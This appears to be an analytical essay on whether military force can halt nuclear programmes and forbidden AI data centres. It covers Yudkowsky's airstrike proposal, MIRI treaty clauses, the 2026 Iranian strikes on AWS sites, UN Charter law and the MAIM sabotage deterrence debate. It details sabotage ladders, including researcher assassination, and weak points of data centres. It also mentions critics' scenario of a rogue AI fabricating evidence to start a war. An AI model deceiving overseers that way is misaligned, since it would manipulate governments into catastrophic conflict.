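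Iran has not let inspectors return to any of the sites bombed in 2025. A new war that began on 28 February 2026 brought further strikes on nuclear facilities, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *UN nuclear watchdog urges Iran to take ‘steps’ towards inspections*. Israel National News' *Iran's enriched uranium raises alarm as Western powers demand inspections* (2026) reported that the United States, Britain, France and Germany were still demanding access in November. Unlike in Iraq, where force had brought inspectors in, the use of force against Iran was followed by their exclusion from the most important sites.

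As a result, the IAEA cannot establish the present size, composition or location of Iran's uranium stockpile. The agency's last estimate, 440.9 kilograms, is for 13 June 2025, according to EconoTimes' *IAEA Chief Presses Iran for Access as Uranium Stockpile Remains Unverified* (2026).

If all of it survives at 60%, it contains

440.9 × 0.60 = 265 kilograms of uranium-235

The IAEA counts 25 kilograms of uranium-235 as roughly enough for one bomb, so Iran would have enough for about ten. That matches the estimate of nine or ten in *Trump Vowed to Thwart Iran’s Nuclear Program. Here’s Where That Stands* (Jakes, 2026). Iran would still need to enrich the uranium further and build the weapons. But most of the enrichment work comes before uranium reaches 60%, so a fairly small hidden plant could do the rest, which is why the missing plant at Isfahan worries inspectors so much.

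Jakes reports that officials and experts think the war may have slowed Iran's programme but has not stopped it. Former intelligence and security officials quoted in Ynet's *There's no single component that, if destroyed, would make Iran's nuclear program* (2026) think Iran still has advanced centrifuges and the expertise to rebuild. Iran may also have a safer place to rebuild. Al-Monitor's *Could Iran’s nuclear ambitions harden as war escalates?* (2026) described new alarm about a site at Pickaxe Mountain, which Trump had repeatedly threatened to strike.

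The delay therefore depends on Iran's goal. Iran may need years to replace its large enrichment plants, but perhaps much less time to make a first bomb from material it already has.

The strikes may also have made Iran's leaders more determined. American intelligence agencies think that Mojtaba Khamenei, who succeeded his father as supreme leader, wants the bomb more than his father did, according to *Iran's leadership increasingly interested in development of nuclear weapons* in The Jerusalem Post. This resembles Saddam's reaction to the Osirak raid, but Khamenei may have already wanted the bomb this much before the strikes.

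The war has also hurt the attackers. *Six months into Iran war, nuclear threat remains, Hormuz is disrupted* (Ben Ari, 2026) reported in August that Iran was still disrupting shipping in the Strait of Hormuz and that the war was draining American weapons stocks and political support.

### Why nobody attacked the Soviet Union, China or North Korea

The United States was the only country with nuclear weapons from 1945 to 1949, but it did not use them to keep the Soviet Union from building its own. It proposed international control through the Baruch Plan and did not take up calls for an ultimatum, such as Bertrand Russell's.

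An American attack on the Soviet nuclear programme would probably have failed. The United States had only about 50 atomic bombs in 1948 and did not know where all the important Soviet facilities were. The Soviet army could have responded by invading Western Europe. American leaders also thought they had more time. In July 1949 the CIA considered mid-1953 the most likely date for a first Soviet bomb, but the Soviet Union tested one the following month. Many Americans would also have found an unprovoked war immoral. Some prominent Americans called for preventive strikes in the 1950s, but by then the Soviet Union could retaliate with nuclear weapons.

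President Kennedy came closer to attacking China. Fuhrmann records that Kennedy's officials considered sending Taiwanese saboteurs and even using tactical nuclear weapons against Chinese nuclear sites. They sounded out Moscow in 1963 but got no encouragement. The United States held back partly because of the likely military costs, and China tested its first bomb in 1964. In 1969 the Soviet Union, which was fighting China on their border, seriously considered attacking its nuclear sites but also held back.

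In 1994, American aircraft could probably have destroyed North Korea's one conspicuous nuclear complex, at Yongbyon. William Perry, then the US defence secretary, later said that officials "were prepared to risk a war to stop it". But North Korea could have responded by shelling Seoul, which is close to the border, and invading the South. General Gary Luck warned that "they will be coming south" if the United States repeated the Osirak raid in North Korea.

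The two governments made a deal instead. North Korea froze plutonium production at Yongbyon for about eight years in return for fuel and a promise of new reactors. The deal collapsed in 2002 after the United States accused North Korea of secretly enriching uranium, and North Korea tested a bomb in 2006. Sanctions did not stop the programme, partly because China never fully enforced them for fear that North Korea would collapse. Negotiation did not stop it either, but it delayed plutonium production for longer than Stuxnet delayed Iran.

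### When does force work?

Fuhrmann and Kreps (2010), in *Targeting Nuclear Programs in War and Peace*, tested statistically which nuclear programmes other states attack, using every known case from 1941 to 2000 in which one state struck another's nuclear facilities or seriously considered doing so. States were much more likely to attack a country they had already fought, and much more likely to consider attacking an authoritarian government than a democracy.

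Earlier violent conflict had an estimated effect of 2.845 on the model's scale, with a standard error of 1.006. The 95% range is about 0.9 to 4.8, so conflict almost certainly matters, but the size of its effect is very uncertain. In 2020, Fox and colleagues reran Fuhrmann and Kreps's analysis with the original data and code and got the same figure. This rules out a slip in the calculation but adds no new cases.

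An earlier version of the study found that fear of retaliation or condemnation did not generally deter attacks. This fits poorly with the American decisions on China and North Korea, or with India's decision not to bomb a Pakistani enrichment plant in the 1980s, which Fuhrmann attributes partly to fear of international condemnation. The statistics may be more useful for identifying which programmes alarm other states than for explaining why a government close to attacking changes its mind.

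Kreps and Fuhrmann also examined whether 16 attacks from 1942 to 2007 worked. Peacetime attacks delayed the target's programme, but only modestly. Wartime attacks had less effect, because bombs missed or the attackers did not know where the important sites were.

In January 2012, Fuhrmann and Kreps applied both sets of findings to Iran in *Military Strikes against Iran's Nuclear Facilities*. They thought an attack was less likely than the media suggested because Iran had never fought a direct war with Israel or the United States. Israel and Iran exchanged direct strikes in 2024, and Iran's nuclear sites were bombed a year later.

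They also predicted that an attack would not work well, because Iran had spread its programme over many sites, might have secret sites, and had enough skilled people to rebuild without foreign suppliers. The evidence since 2025 supports this prediction so far.

Across these cases, force worked best against one or a few targets that the attacker could find. Osirak and al-Kibar were single reactors. Iraq dispersed and hid its facilities after 1981, and the much larger bombing campaign of 1991 missed many of them. But Yongbyon was also easy to find, so a visible target is not enough.

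The attacker must also be able to survive the response. In 1981 Iraq was fighting Iran and had no missiles that could reach Israel. Syria could have done more damage but chose not to. No state has destroyed the nuclear programme of a country that already had the bomb. Iraq came nearest to trying in 1991, when it fired missiles at Israel's Dimona plant, but none landed near it.

Destroying a building rarely ends a programme if the scientists survive and their government still wants a bomb. Syria could not rebuild without help, but Iraq restarted its programme by another route and abandoned it only under inspection and sanctions. Ramberg expects that without inspectors on the ground, an attacker will have to bomb repeatedly, as the United States and Israel have now done in Iran.

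The effect of an attack also depends on how advanced the programme is. In the Belfer Center's *Attacks on Nuclear Infrastructure*, Braut-Hegghammer suggests that a state just starting out may decide a bomb is too expensive after losing its first facilities, while a state that can already make its own nuclear material may speed up its programme. An early attack is therefore more likely to work, but harder to justify, because the target may never have built a weapon.

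These conclusions rest on very few cases. Fuhrmann and Kreps counted only two peacetime air strikes between 1941 and 2012, both by Israel. Fuhrmann's survey describes more than a dozen attacks on states without nuclear weapons, but they hit only the programmes of Iraq, Iran, Syria and wartime Germany. Repeated raids on the same country are weak evidence of how others would respond.

Governments also tend to attack when they expect to succeed with consequences they can accept, so the record probably makes force look more effective than it would be against China or North Korea. But they also pick the programmes that frighten them most, whose owners may be unusually determined to rebuild, and this would make force look less effective. Successful threats are even harder to count, because a ruler who abandons a weapons programme for fear of attack has little reason to admit it.

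## Could force stop a country from building forbidden data centres?

The best-known call to enforce limits on AI by military means appeared in *Time* magazine in March 2023. Eliezer Yudkowsky wrote it just after an open letter had asked AI laboratories to pause for six months, which he thought was far too little. He wanted an indefinite, worldwide ban on large new training runs, with no exceptions for governments or armed forces. Governments would shut down the large clusters of AI chips, track every chip sold, and cap the compute used in training, lowering the cap as algorithms improved.

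The ban would also apply to countries that had never agreed to it. Yudkowsky wrote that if intelligence agencies found one of them building a cluster, other governments should fear a war less than a breach of the ban, and should "be willing to destroy a rogue datacenter by airstrike". He also wrote that nuclear-armed countries that had agreed to the ban should make clear that they would "run some risk of nuclear exchange" to make large training runs less likely.

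Some readers took this as a call for nuclear strikes. Yudkowsky answered that he had meant conventional strikes, and that governments should be ready to carry them out against a country that would not stop, even if it had nuclear weapons and threatened to use them. He asked governments to accept the risk of nuclear retaliation, but wrote that the taboo against using nuclear weapons first still makes sense.

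He granted that most treaties bind only the countries that sign them, and that an alliance threatening to bomb a non-member would be extraordinary. He did not expect governments to adopt the idea.

### The clauses on force

MIRI's researchers have since written the idea into two model texts with nearly identical clauses on force. One is the 2025 agreement by Scher and colleagues. The other is *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, which accompanies Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*.

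In both, a member that suspects another member of cheating first asks for an explanation. The accused government has 36 hours to acknowledge the request and five days to answer it. The council that runs the agreement can then order an inspection, and the accused must open the site within 24 hours, so inspectors would arrive after about a week. A cluster of 100,000 chips can reach the ceiling of 10^24 FLOP in hours, so this procedure is useful only if it starts while the cluster is still under construction. If the council finds a violation, it can demand more monitoring, take away chips, call for sanctions or recommend "Protective Actions".

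Protective Actions include cyberattacks on the project, seizure of its chips, and military strikes on its hardware. Any member may take them against another member or an outsider without a prior vote, if it has credible evidence that the target is trying to build superintelligence or is about to try. Except in an emergency, the member must first use milder measures such as trade sanctions, restrictions on assets, visa bans and an appeal to the UN Security Council. Under the companion treaty, the member would not have to prove the target's intent, because any unauthorised training above the limits counts as an attempt to build superintelligence.

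The attacker would have to keep harm to civilians low "wherever practical, subject to mission requirements". It could not seize territory or overthrow the government. It would also have to publish a statement naming the targets and the conditions under which it would stop. The other members would promise in advance not to retaliate against a measured attack or treat it as a provocation.

The council reviews each attack only after it has happened. The 2025 agreement's consensus rule would let the United States or China block a finding against itself. The companion treaty's fifteen-member council decides most matters by majority.

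A state could leave either arrangement with 12 months' notice, but it would first have to give up or disable its large chip clusters. If it later tried to build superintelligence, members could still attack it.

Scher and colleagues concede that similar agreements usually leave such threats unstated. They state theirs explicitly because they think deterrence depends on it, especially against a government that wrongly expects superintelligence to be beneficial. MIRI's *Summary* argues that the agreement as a whole is meant to prevent wars. Even without the agreement, governments that understood the danger might attack each other's projects. The agreement would give them inspections and a way to settle disputes before they resorted to force.

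### Does every country have to join?

Cautious countries would have little reason to join an agreement that a few refusals could wreck. The MIRI Technical Governance Team answers that a coalition could hold without every state joining, as long as it included the United States, China and the few countries that control the supply of chips.

Such a coalition would stop outsiders from buying or renting its chips. It would ban imports of their AI services and forbid its citizens to help them, including citizens who had moved abroad. Countries that joined would get access to the coalition's computing power for permitted uses. Outsiders would gradually fall further behind as their existing chips wore out or became obsolete. Force would be needed only against a state that had collected enough chips despite these measures.

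The team admits that a pause cannot remove the risk completely without worldwide coverage. It also says that coalition members might abandon the agreement and start racing too if they were unsure they could stop an outsider's project.

MIRI's examples are less reassuring than its argument. It cites North Korea and Iran to show how the world can deal with a state that seeks dangerous technology, but North Korea built nuclear weapons despite sanctions. By MIRI's own reasoning, one such failure with AI would be enough to cause a catastrophe.

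### How does a data centre compare with a nuclear site?

| | Large AI data centre | Nuclear weapons programme |
|---|---|---|
| Size | From one large building to a campus of many square kilometres | A reactor is one large building; centrifuges fit in halls of various sizes |
| Electricity | Almost 130 megawatts for 100,000 H100 chips, before cooling | Modern centrifuges need fairly little |
| Visibility from space | Buildings, substations and waste heat are hard to hide | Reactors are conspicuous; buried centrifuges may not be |
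| Hardening | Mostly ordinary industrial buildings, though some are in old mines and bunkers | Iran built an enrichment plant inside a mountain |
| Dispersal | Easy for serving customers, harder for training | Hard for a reactor, easier for centrifuges |
| Civilian use | Banking, payments, government services | Electricity, research, medical isotopes |
| Replacing the equipment | Needs chips from very few suppliers | Iran makes its own centrifuges |
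| What survives an attack | Staff and any copies of the model | Scientists and any hidden uranium or plutonium |

A large data centre is an easier target than an enrichment plant in most of these respects. The data centre also depends on transformers, generators and cooling equipment, much of which stands outdoors. An attacker could stop the chips by destroying that equipment without destroying the building. But if the data centre shared its substations with a city, destroying them would cut the city's power too.

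Chips are also harder to replace than centrifuges. A government that lost 100,000 chips would have to buy or smuggle another 100,000 while the coalition tried to stop it. Most countries would therefore be more like Syria, which could not rebuild its reactor without foreign help, than like Iran.

Bombing a data centre may not destroy a model that has finished training, because even a model with a trillion weights fits on a pocket-sized drive. If staff have already copied it, the state could run it on far fewer chips than it needed for training, or give it to someone else. An attack therefore has to come before the training run ends. Israel faced a similar deadline at Osirak, because bombing the reactor after it had started operating could have spread radioactive material.

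### Attacks on data centres in the Gulf

On 1 March, during the 2026 war, Iranian drones directly hit two Amazon Web Services (AWS) sites in the United Arab Emirates, and an explosion damaged a site in Bahrain. The Uptime Institute, which studies data centres, considers this the first confirmed military attack on one of the very large cloud companies, according to Tom's Hardware's *Iranian drone strikes hit three AWS data centers*.

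Fortune's *Iran's revenge drones damage data centers for Amazon Web Services* (2026) reported that Iranian drones damaged buildings and power supplies, and that water used to fight the fires caused further damage. *Iran's attacks on Amazon data centers in UAE, Bahrain* (Kahn, 2026) described how banking and payment services failed. Within days, AWS warned that repairs would take a long time, according to Bloomberg's *Drone Strikes Damage Amazon Data Centers in the UAE and Bahrain* (2026).

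More than six months after the Iranian strikes, AWS's Bahrain region was still offline, and AWS said it could not recover data held only in one of its three UAE zones. But Haranas (2026), in *AWS ‘Unable To Restore’ Data Centers Hit By Iran Strikes*, also reported that most customers had resumed work in other regions, using backups or data they could still copy. Tom's Hardware reported in *AWS tells clients to abandon Middle East data centers* that AWS had given no date for full recovery.

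Some of the damage may have come later. In July Iran claimed to have destroyed Amazon's main site in Bahrain with cruise missiles. The claim was unconfirmed when TechSpot published *Iran claims it destroyed Amazon's main data hub in Bahrain* (2026), but Tom's Hardware later reported the missile strike as fact.

These were general cloud facilities, and Iran attacked them because of Amazon's support for the US military, not to slow AI development. The attacks still show that drones can put a modern data centre out of use for months, though this may achieve little if the owner has computers elsewhere. A state with a single large cluster and no access to new chips would be much worse off than Amazon's customers were.

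The attacks also changed what the UAE plans to build. It had intended to put 5 gigawatts of AI data centres on one 26-square-kilometre campus in Abu Dhabi. The campus would use about as much electricity as five large nuclear reactors produce. In April Iran released a video with a map of the first part, a $30 billion cluster called Stargate UAE, whose location had not been public. The Straits Times' *UAE revises AI data center plan after Iranian attacks, sources say* (2026) reported in September that the government would probably spread the rest of the project across the country. Officials were considering air defences, blast-resistant concrete and underground sites, and might put the most sensitive computers inside mountains. G42, the Emirati company leading the project, replied that work was progressing as planned.

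The UAE's reaction resembles Iraq's after the Osirak raid, and later attackers may therefore find data centres much harder targets than Iran did.

### Five premises and three targets

Force can stop a forbidden data centre only if the coalition finds the site in time and is able to destroy it. The coalition must also be willing to attack and able to bear the retaliation. For the threat alone to work, the target must believe the coalition would attack. After an attack or a threat, the work must not resume in secret.

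If each of these five conditions were 80% likely, given that the earlier ones held, the chance of all five would be 0.8^5, or about 33%. A threat might still deter at those odds, because few governments would want to build something so expensive with a one-in-three chance of losing it. But a government that expected superintelligence to make it the dominant power might take the risk.

The answers vary a great deal with the target:

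| Premise | Small state | Rich state allied with coalition members | Nuclear power |
|---|---|---|---|
| The coalition finds the site in time | Likely if it is large | Almost certain | Likely for large sites, less so for military ones |
| It can destroy the site | Yes | Yes, unless the state disperses or buries it | Only in part, and with heavy losses |
| It will attack, and the target believes this | Probably | Doubtful | Very doubtful |
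| It can bear the retaliation | Usually | Yes, but at a high political cost | Perhaps not |
| The work does not resume in hiding | Likely while the chip embargo holds | Likely if suppliers withdraw | Unlikely if the country makes its own chips |

The case for force is strongest against a small country with no chip industry, no nuclear weapons and no powerful friends. But the coalition would also need force least often against such a country, because it would have to import the chips for a large data centre, and an embargo would probably stop the project first.

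A smuggled cluster would be the more realistic problem. At the 2025 price, 1,000 H100s would cost about $31 million, which almost any government could afford. The chips could reach the treaty's ceiling within a month and would be hard to find. An air force can't bomb a site it doesn't know about, so the threat of bombing would deter a government from using smuggled chips only if informants or inspectors were likely to find them.

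Critics also object to such an attack on moral grounds. Suppose Uganda, which had not signed any agreement, trained a large model to find a cure for a disease that was killing its people. The coalition would order it to stop, and would bomb it if it refused. The companion treaty allows exceptions for medical AI, but its council would have to approve them by a two-thirds majority, and Uganda would have no vote in choosing the council unless it joined the treaty.

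**A rich ally.** If a state in the UAE's position refused to join, the site would be easy to find, since American companies are helping to build it. Construction began in 2025, with the first 200 megawatts due in 2026, so the coalition would have had about a year to act before any chips were running. Two hundred megawatts could run nearly 160,000 H100s, not counting cooling, and once switched on these would reach the ceiling in less than five hours.

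Dispersal would make the site harder to destroy. Suppose the state divided its 5 gigawatts among 25 sites, and the coalition had a 90% chance of finding and destroying each one. If the outcomes were independent, the chance of destroying all 25 would be

0.9^25 = 0.07, or 7%

On average, two or three sites would survive, each with enough chips to pass the ceiling in hours. To have a 90% chance of destroying every site, the coalition would need a success rate of 99.6% at each. It could improve its odds by attacking again, but only at the sites it had found.

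The weakest premise is that the coalition would attack at all. The site of Stargate UAE is near Al Dhafra Air Base, which hosts American troops, and the United States would be bombing equipment that its own companies had helped to install. Few people would believe such a threat. The United States would do better to end deliveries and order its companies to leave. The UAE agreed to cut its AI ties with China in return for American chips and technology, so it depends on American goodwill for replacements and support.

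Under the MIRI agreement, any member may attack without a vote, so China could decide that the American response was too slow and bomb the site. The United States would have promised not to retaliate for a measured attack, even one on its own ally. China could also use its place on the council to block a finding that it had acted wrongly. It is hard to imagine the US Senate approving such a treaty, or China accepting one that let the United States do the same to a country friendly to China.

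**A nuclear power.** Russia, Pakistan and North Korea have nuclear weapons but cannot make advanced AI chips, so an embargo could work against them too. If it failed, the coalition would have to attack with aircraft or missiles, and the target might think a larger attack was starting, including one on its nuclear forces. The target would know the danger this posed to the coalition and might reasonably expect it to back down.

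The United States and China would be the hardest countries to stop if either decided to leave the agreement and race. Either could defend its data centres, replace many lost chips and answer an attack with nuclear weapons. Both could also keep computers in military bases that no inspector had visited. Nobody could safely force either to obey the rule that a departing state must first hand over its large clusters. The agreement would then depend on whether the two could deter each other.

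### Would an attack be legal?

Article 2(4) of the UN Charter forbids "the threat or use of force" between states. The Charter allows two main exceptions, and the MIRI texts appeal to both.

The first is authorisation by the Security Council. Under Chapter VII of the UN Charter, the council can approve force against a threat to international peace, even before an attack. It could decide that building superintelligence was such a threat. This would be the clearest legal basis for bombing a data centre, but it requires nine of the council's fifteen votes and no veto from the United States, China, Russia, Britain or France. Any of these five could block an attack on itself or an ally. A treaty among some states could not replace the council's approval, since Article 103 gives the Charter priority over other treaties.

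The second exception is self-defence. Article 51 preserves this right "if an armed attack occurs", and lawyers have argued for decades about whether a state must wait to be attacked. On the strict reading it must, but many governments and lawyers accept *anticipatory self-defence* against an attack that is about to happen. They often cite the *Caroline*, an American steamer that British forces destroyed in 1837 because it was supplying rebels in Canada. Daniel Webster, the US secretary of state, replied that such an act was justified only if the need for self-defence was "instant, overwhelming, leaving no choice of means, and no moment for deliberation".

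Bombing a half-built data centre would almost certainly fail Webster's test. It would be a preventive strike, aimed at a danger that might arise later, although Yudkowsky and the MIRI texts use the word "pre-emptive". The builder might also have no wish to attack anybody. A government that causes a catastrophe by losing control of its AI hasn't launched an armed attack in the usual sense.

Supporters of a strike could reply that the last chance to prevent the disaster would come long before the disaster itself. In 2002 the George W. Bush administration used similar reasoning to argue for a looser definition of imminence when terrorists or hostile states might get weapons of mass destruction. Most governments did not accept the change. A UN panel concluded in 2004 that a state worried about a more distant threat should take its evidence to the Security Council.

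Israel's 1981 raid on Iraq's Osirak reactor is a weak legal precedent because the Security Council unanimously condemned it, with the United States voting in favour. In a comment on *Pausing AI Developments Isn't Enough*, a copy of Yudkowsky's article on the Effective Altruism Forum, one reader who thought Israel had been right to attack still objected that the raid was unlawful and that no treaty had approved it. A treaty that authorised such attacks in advance would be new. The other precedents that Scher and colleagues list, including Stuxnet and the 2025 strikes on Iran, show what powerful states have done, but not that it was legal.

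Members might try to solve the problem by consenting, when they join, to attacks on their own territory. Consent can make foreign military action lawful, but lawyers disagree about whether a government can give it years in advance and still be bound if it later objects. Members' consent also would not cover attacks on countries that never joined.

The Charter also bans threats. In 1996 the International Court of Justice advised that if an attack would be illegal, so would a declared readiness to carry it out. A public warning to non-members, which is essential according to both Yudkowsky and the MIRI texts, could therefore break the law even without an attack.

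None of this would physically stop a determined coalition. Stratechery's *Anthropic and Alignment* argues that international law has no enforcer, so the relative power of states decides what happens. But breaking the law would still harm the coalition. Neighbouring countries might close their airspace to it, and governments it hoped to recruit might decide that it was a greater danger to them than AI.

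### Nuclear brinkmanship or law enforcement?

Critics of Yudkowsky's proposal call it nuclear blackmail and ask Americans to imagine it in reverse. Suppose China announced that AI threatened humanity and said it would bomb data centres in Silicon Valley unless the United States dismantled OpenAI within six months. The United States would almost certainly refuse, because it would suspect a bluff and fear further ultimatums if it gave in. It would probably speed up its AI programme and move the computers somewhere safer. China would then have to back down or start a war between nuclear powers, and neither would make AI safer.

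The comparison leaves out that members of the coalition would already have stopped their own projects, so they would be asking the target to accept a rule they followed themselves. That might make it easier for the target to comply, but it would not help much if the target's government considered the danger imaginary.

Yudkowsky replies that every serious law rests on force, because people who break it go to jail and the police may shoot them if they try to escape. He thinks writers who propose a law should admit this, as George Orwell and Robert Heinlein did, and he distinguishes lawful force from vigilante violence. He returned to the subject in the essay *Only Law Can Prevent Extinction*, which begins with the humorist P. J. O'Rourke's remark that all taxes depend on a gun held to somebody's head.

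The argument works well for a country's own laws, which cover everyone on its territory, but it is less convincing for treaties. Governments enforce most treaties by withdrawing aid or trade, damaging a violator's reputation, or no longer complying themselves. Nobody bombed India, Pakistan or Israel for building nuclear weapons outside the Non-Proliferation Treaty. A coalition that attacked a non-member would impose a rule on a country that had no part in making it, which is closer to war than to policing.

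Yudkowsky also argues that a clear warning makes war less likely. In his view, both world wars began partly because governments had not made plain what they would fight over. If Britain, the United States and China would bomb a Russian data centre, it would be dangerous for Russia to think they were bluffing. This is a good reason to issue a warning only if the coalition has already decided to fight, because a public threat would leave an undecided coalition with a choice between humiliation and a war it did not want.

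Much of the disagreement comes down to how dangerous the data centre is. A simple way to compare the risks is to count expected deaths among people now alive. On that measure, an attack is worth making if

a × s > w × f

where *a* is the chance that the data centre would cause human extinction, *s* is the share of that risk an attack would remove, *w* is the chance that the attack would start a nuclear war, and *f* is the share of humanity such a war would kill. Suppose, purely for illustration, that an attack would halve the risk from AI and carry a 10% chance of a war that killed half of humanity. It would then be justified only if the data centre had more than a 10% chance of causing extinction. Yudkowsky, who expects almost certain death, would order it without much hesitation. Someone who put the risk at 2% would refuse.

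The result depends just as much on whether force works. If the target had hidden sites and an attack removed only a tenth of the risk, the chance of extinction would have to exceed 50% to justify the attack. If the attack drove the target to build faster and less carefully, *s* would be negative, and no estimate of the danger could justify attacking. Counting future generations would favour the attack, as long as it removed some of the risk. The possibility that the threat alone would stop the target from building would also favour it.

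Critics add that a world frightened enough to risk nuclear war over AI would have many alternatives. It could spend hundreds of billions of dollars on safety research, or cut a defiant country off from the internet as well as from chips. These measures would lower the risk from AI, so an attack would have less benefit. MIRI partly accepts this, since its texts make force a last resort. But the texts also allow a member to skip the earlier steps in an emergency, and a country's nearly finished cluster would nearly always look like an emergency.

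An emergency is also when a coalition is most likely to act on bad evidence, as the United States did in Iraq in 2003. Critics warn that an AI already working against humanity could fabricate evidence of a hidden data centre in a nuclear-armed country to get the coalition to start a war. Under the MIRI agreement, the council would not have to review the evidence until after the attack.

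## Would threats of mutual sabotage prevent a race?

Nobody could safely force the United States or China to obey a limit on AI, but each might be able to deter the other from exceeding one. In March 2025 Dan Hendrycks, director of the Center for AI Safety, published *Superintelligence Strategy* with Eric Schmidt, a former chief executive of Google, and Alexandr Wang, then head of the data company Scale AI. They argued that governments would sabotage any foreign project that seemed about to produce superintelligence, so no government would dare to start one. They called this standoff Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM.

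The argument's first premise is that rivals would feel threatened by a country that built superintelligence, whether or not it could control the AI. If that country alone had superintelligence, it might invent weapons that made everyone else's nuclear arsenals useless. If it lost control of the AI, all countries would be in danger. A promise of peaceful use would not reassure rivals, because nothing could force the country to keep it after winning the race.

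Sabotage also looks easier than defence. Training needs billions of dollars' worth of hardware in buildings that are hard to hide. Hendrycks and Khoja (2025), in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, call security at most laboratories "remarkably lax". A company could tighten its security, but doing so would slow its research.

In its simplest form, MAIM needs no treaty or common authority. Each government only has to watch its rivals, prepare its attacks and make its intentions known. *Superintelligence Strategy* combines the claim that governments will behave this way with the claim that they should. Delaney separates the two in *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*.

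### From spying to missiles

Hendrycks and his co-authors most want to deter an *intelligence recursion*, in which AI systems carry out AI research without human help and each generation designs the next. A government would look for signs of one by spying. If it found them, it could secretly corrupt the training run, then move on to open cyberattacks, and then to physical attacks on data centres or their power supply. As a last resort, it could threaten targets unrelated to AI.

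Delaney's more explicit version of this ladder includes hiring criminals to cut cables and assassinating leading researchers. The top step is detonating nuclear weapons high in the atmosphere, which would wreck electronics across the continental United States.

Hendrycks and his co-authors recommend ways to keep such a contest from becoming a war. Governments should discuss in advance what would provoke them, and start with mild measures so that the other side has time to back down. They should build data centres far from cities, so that an attack would kill few people, and learn to tell a dangerous project from a data centre that only serves customers. Inspections could eventually replace some of the spying.

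Governments should also avoid protecting their AI projects so heavily that rivals could no longer disrupt them. This advice is hard to follow exactly. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) points out that security would have to be strong enough to keep models away from criminals and terrorists, yet weak enough for rival governments to see the work and sabotage it.

The advice also conflicts with the case for restraint by one country. Better security would let the leading country pause for longer, but it would also deprive its rival of milder ways to stop it. *Against racing to AGI* (2025), which prefers deterrence to a race, warns that if covert sabotage and cyberattacks stopped working, only the threat of missiles would remain.

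### How does MAIM differ from nuclear deterrence?

The name recalls *mutual assured destruction*, or MAD, the situation in which neither side can start a nuclear war without being destroyed in return.

| | Nuclear deterrence (MAD) | MAIM |
|---|---|---|
| What a government threatens | The enemy's cities and armed forces | The rival's AI project, and other targets if that fails |
| When it acts | After a nuclear attack | Before the rival has superintelligence |
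| How the threat deters | By punishment | Mainly by making the project fail |
| How visible the trigger is | Missile launches are easy to detect | Automated research can look like ordinary AI development |
| Whether the attack must be repeated | One retaliation is enough | Probably, and the target may learn to block the next attack |
| How fast the target recovers | Perhaps never | Quickly from a corrupted training run, slowly from the loss of its chips |

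MAD required each side's weapons to survive a first strike, so that neither side could gain by striking first. MAIM instead depends on first strikes succeeding. The RAND political scientist Michael Mazarr therefore objects in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* that MAIM "inverts the true logic of Cold War MAD".

Wildeford and Delaney, in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won’t work*, list seven features that made nuclear deterrence effective. They think MAIM lacks four of them: a clear trigger, a reliable way to observe it, certainty about who is attacking, and a shared understanding of the rules. They are unsure whether it has the other three: means of response that would survive an attack, a response that would work, and technology that governments could keep under control.

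### Would sabotage cost enough to deter anyone?

RAND researchers Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr responded to the proposal within days in *Seeking stability in the competition for AI advantage* (2025). One of their objections is that a country loses about as much by giving up its AI programme as by having it sabotaged, so it might as well try to finish first.

MIRI's *Refining MAIM* (2025) develops this point with a standard distinction in deterrence theory. *Deterrence by denial* convinces a country that its plan will fail, while *deterrence by punishment* convinces it that it will be worse off even if the plan succeeds. MAIM relies mainly on denial, which is usually more stable but has to be very reliable when a country would gain a lot by succeeding.

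Suppose a government values sole control of superintelligence at 100 times the cost of the project. If sabotage only stops the project, trying is worthwhile whenever the chance of success is above 1%, so the saboteur has to succeed more than 99% of the time. Suppose the saboteur also adds a punishment worth 50 times the cost whenever it stops the project. If *q* is the chance that it does, the government expects to gain from trying as long as

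(1 − q) × 100 > 1 + 50q

Sabotage then has to work only 66% of the time. But a punishment that large would probably mean attacks on the wider economy or the armed forces. A cautious government might give up even if sabotage were less likely to work than this, as MIRI acknowledges, because leaders often dislike risking a huge investment even when the average payoff is good.

MIRI doubts that sabotage could come close to 99%. Developers watch training runs closely and can restore a saved copy if something damages the model. A computer worm might destroy some chips, but even Stuxnet probably affected only 11% of the centrifuges it could have reached. In war games that MIRI's researcher observed, the United States and China often sabotaged each other's AI projects, but both continued more slowly.

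How much sabotage slows a project depends on how often attacks succeed and how far each one sets the project back. If a project needs 12 months and loses three months of progress every six months, it will take 24. If backups reduce each loss to one month, it will take just over 14. Sabotage stops the project only if each attack comes before the developers have made up for the last one.

Rehman and colleagues also doubt that the attacks are practical. As Mazarr restates their argument, neither country could hit hundreds of AI-related targets in the other's homeland without using nuclear weapons, and a country that reached superintelligence before the attack could use it to protect itself. Hundreds of targets may be an overestimate, since an attacker would need to disable only the sites able to train the most advanced models, though those would also be the best defended.

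### Would a government carry out the threat?

Wildeford and Delaney argue that a government might have good reason not to attack. In 2018 the first Trump administration declared that the United States might respond to a sufficiently damaging cyberattack with nuclear weapons. China would have to consider this before disabling an American data centre, even with a cyberattack. It might rather risk American domination than nuclear war.

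The United States could also try to escape the standoff by promising massive retaliation for any sabotage, hardening its data centres and hiding its progress. Wildeford and Delaney call this risky, but not obviously riskier than MAIM without clear rules.

Delaney has put rough odds on the whole argument, taking China as the saboteur. He gives a 70% chance that China would expect to lose nearly all its power if the United States alone had superintelligence. If so, he thinks there is a 60% chance that it would carry out attacks that delayed American AI by at least six months. He then gives a 60% chance that the United States would back down instead of risking a world war. Together these come to

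0.7 × 0.6 × 0.6 = 0.25

These are one researcher's judgements, and they cover only the beginning of a standoff. One side might still break out secretly a few years later.

Russia is a further problem because it has more reason than China to attack and less reason to fear an attack in kind. It is too far behind to win the race, so it would lose little if another country sabotaged its AI projects. Hendrycks and Khoja themselves think such a country might choose open war if it lost hope of disrupting or stealing the leader's models.

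### Can rivals see the danger in time?

Jason Ross Arnold objects in *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (AI Frontiers, 2025) that governments cannot see enough to know when to attack. Spies and satellites can count chips and data centres, but those counts are poor guides to progress if someone finds a better algorithm. DeepSeek-R1 surprised senior American officials in January 2025 because its makers had needed much less hardware than American companies used for comparable models.

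The mistakes could go in either direction. American officials might see China stockpiling chips and order an attack, then learn that China was preparing a national cloud service. Or they might miss a new type of model and do nothing until China had won. Arnold also worries that spying itself will raise tensions, because an agent who checks on a rival's progress can hardly avoid learning how to copy it.

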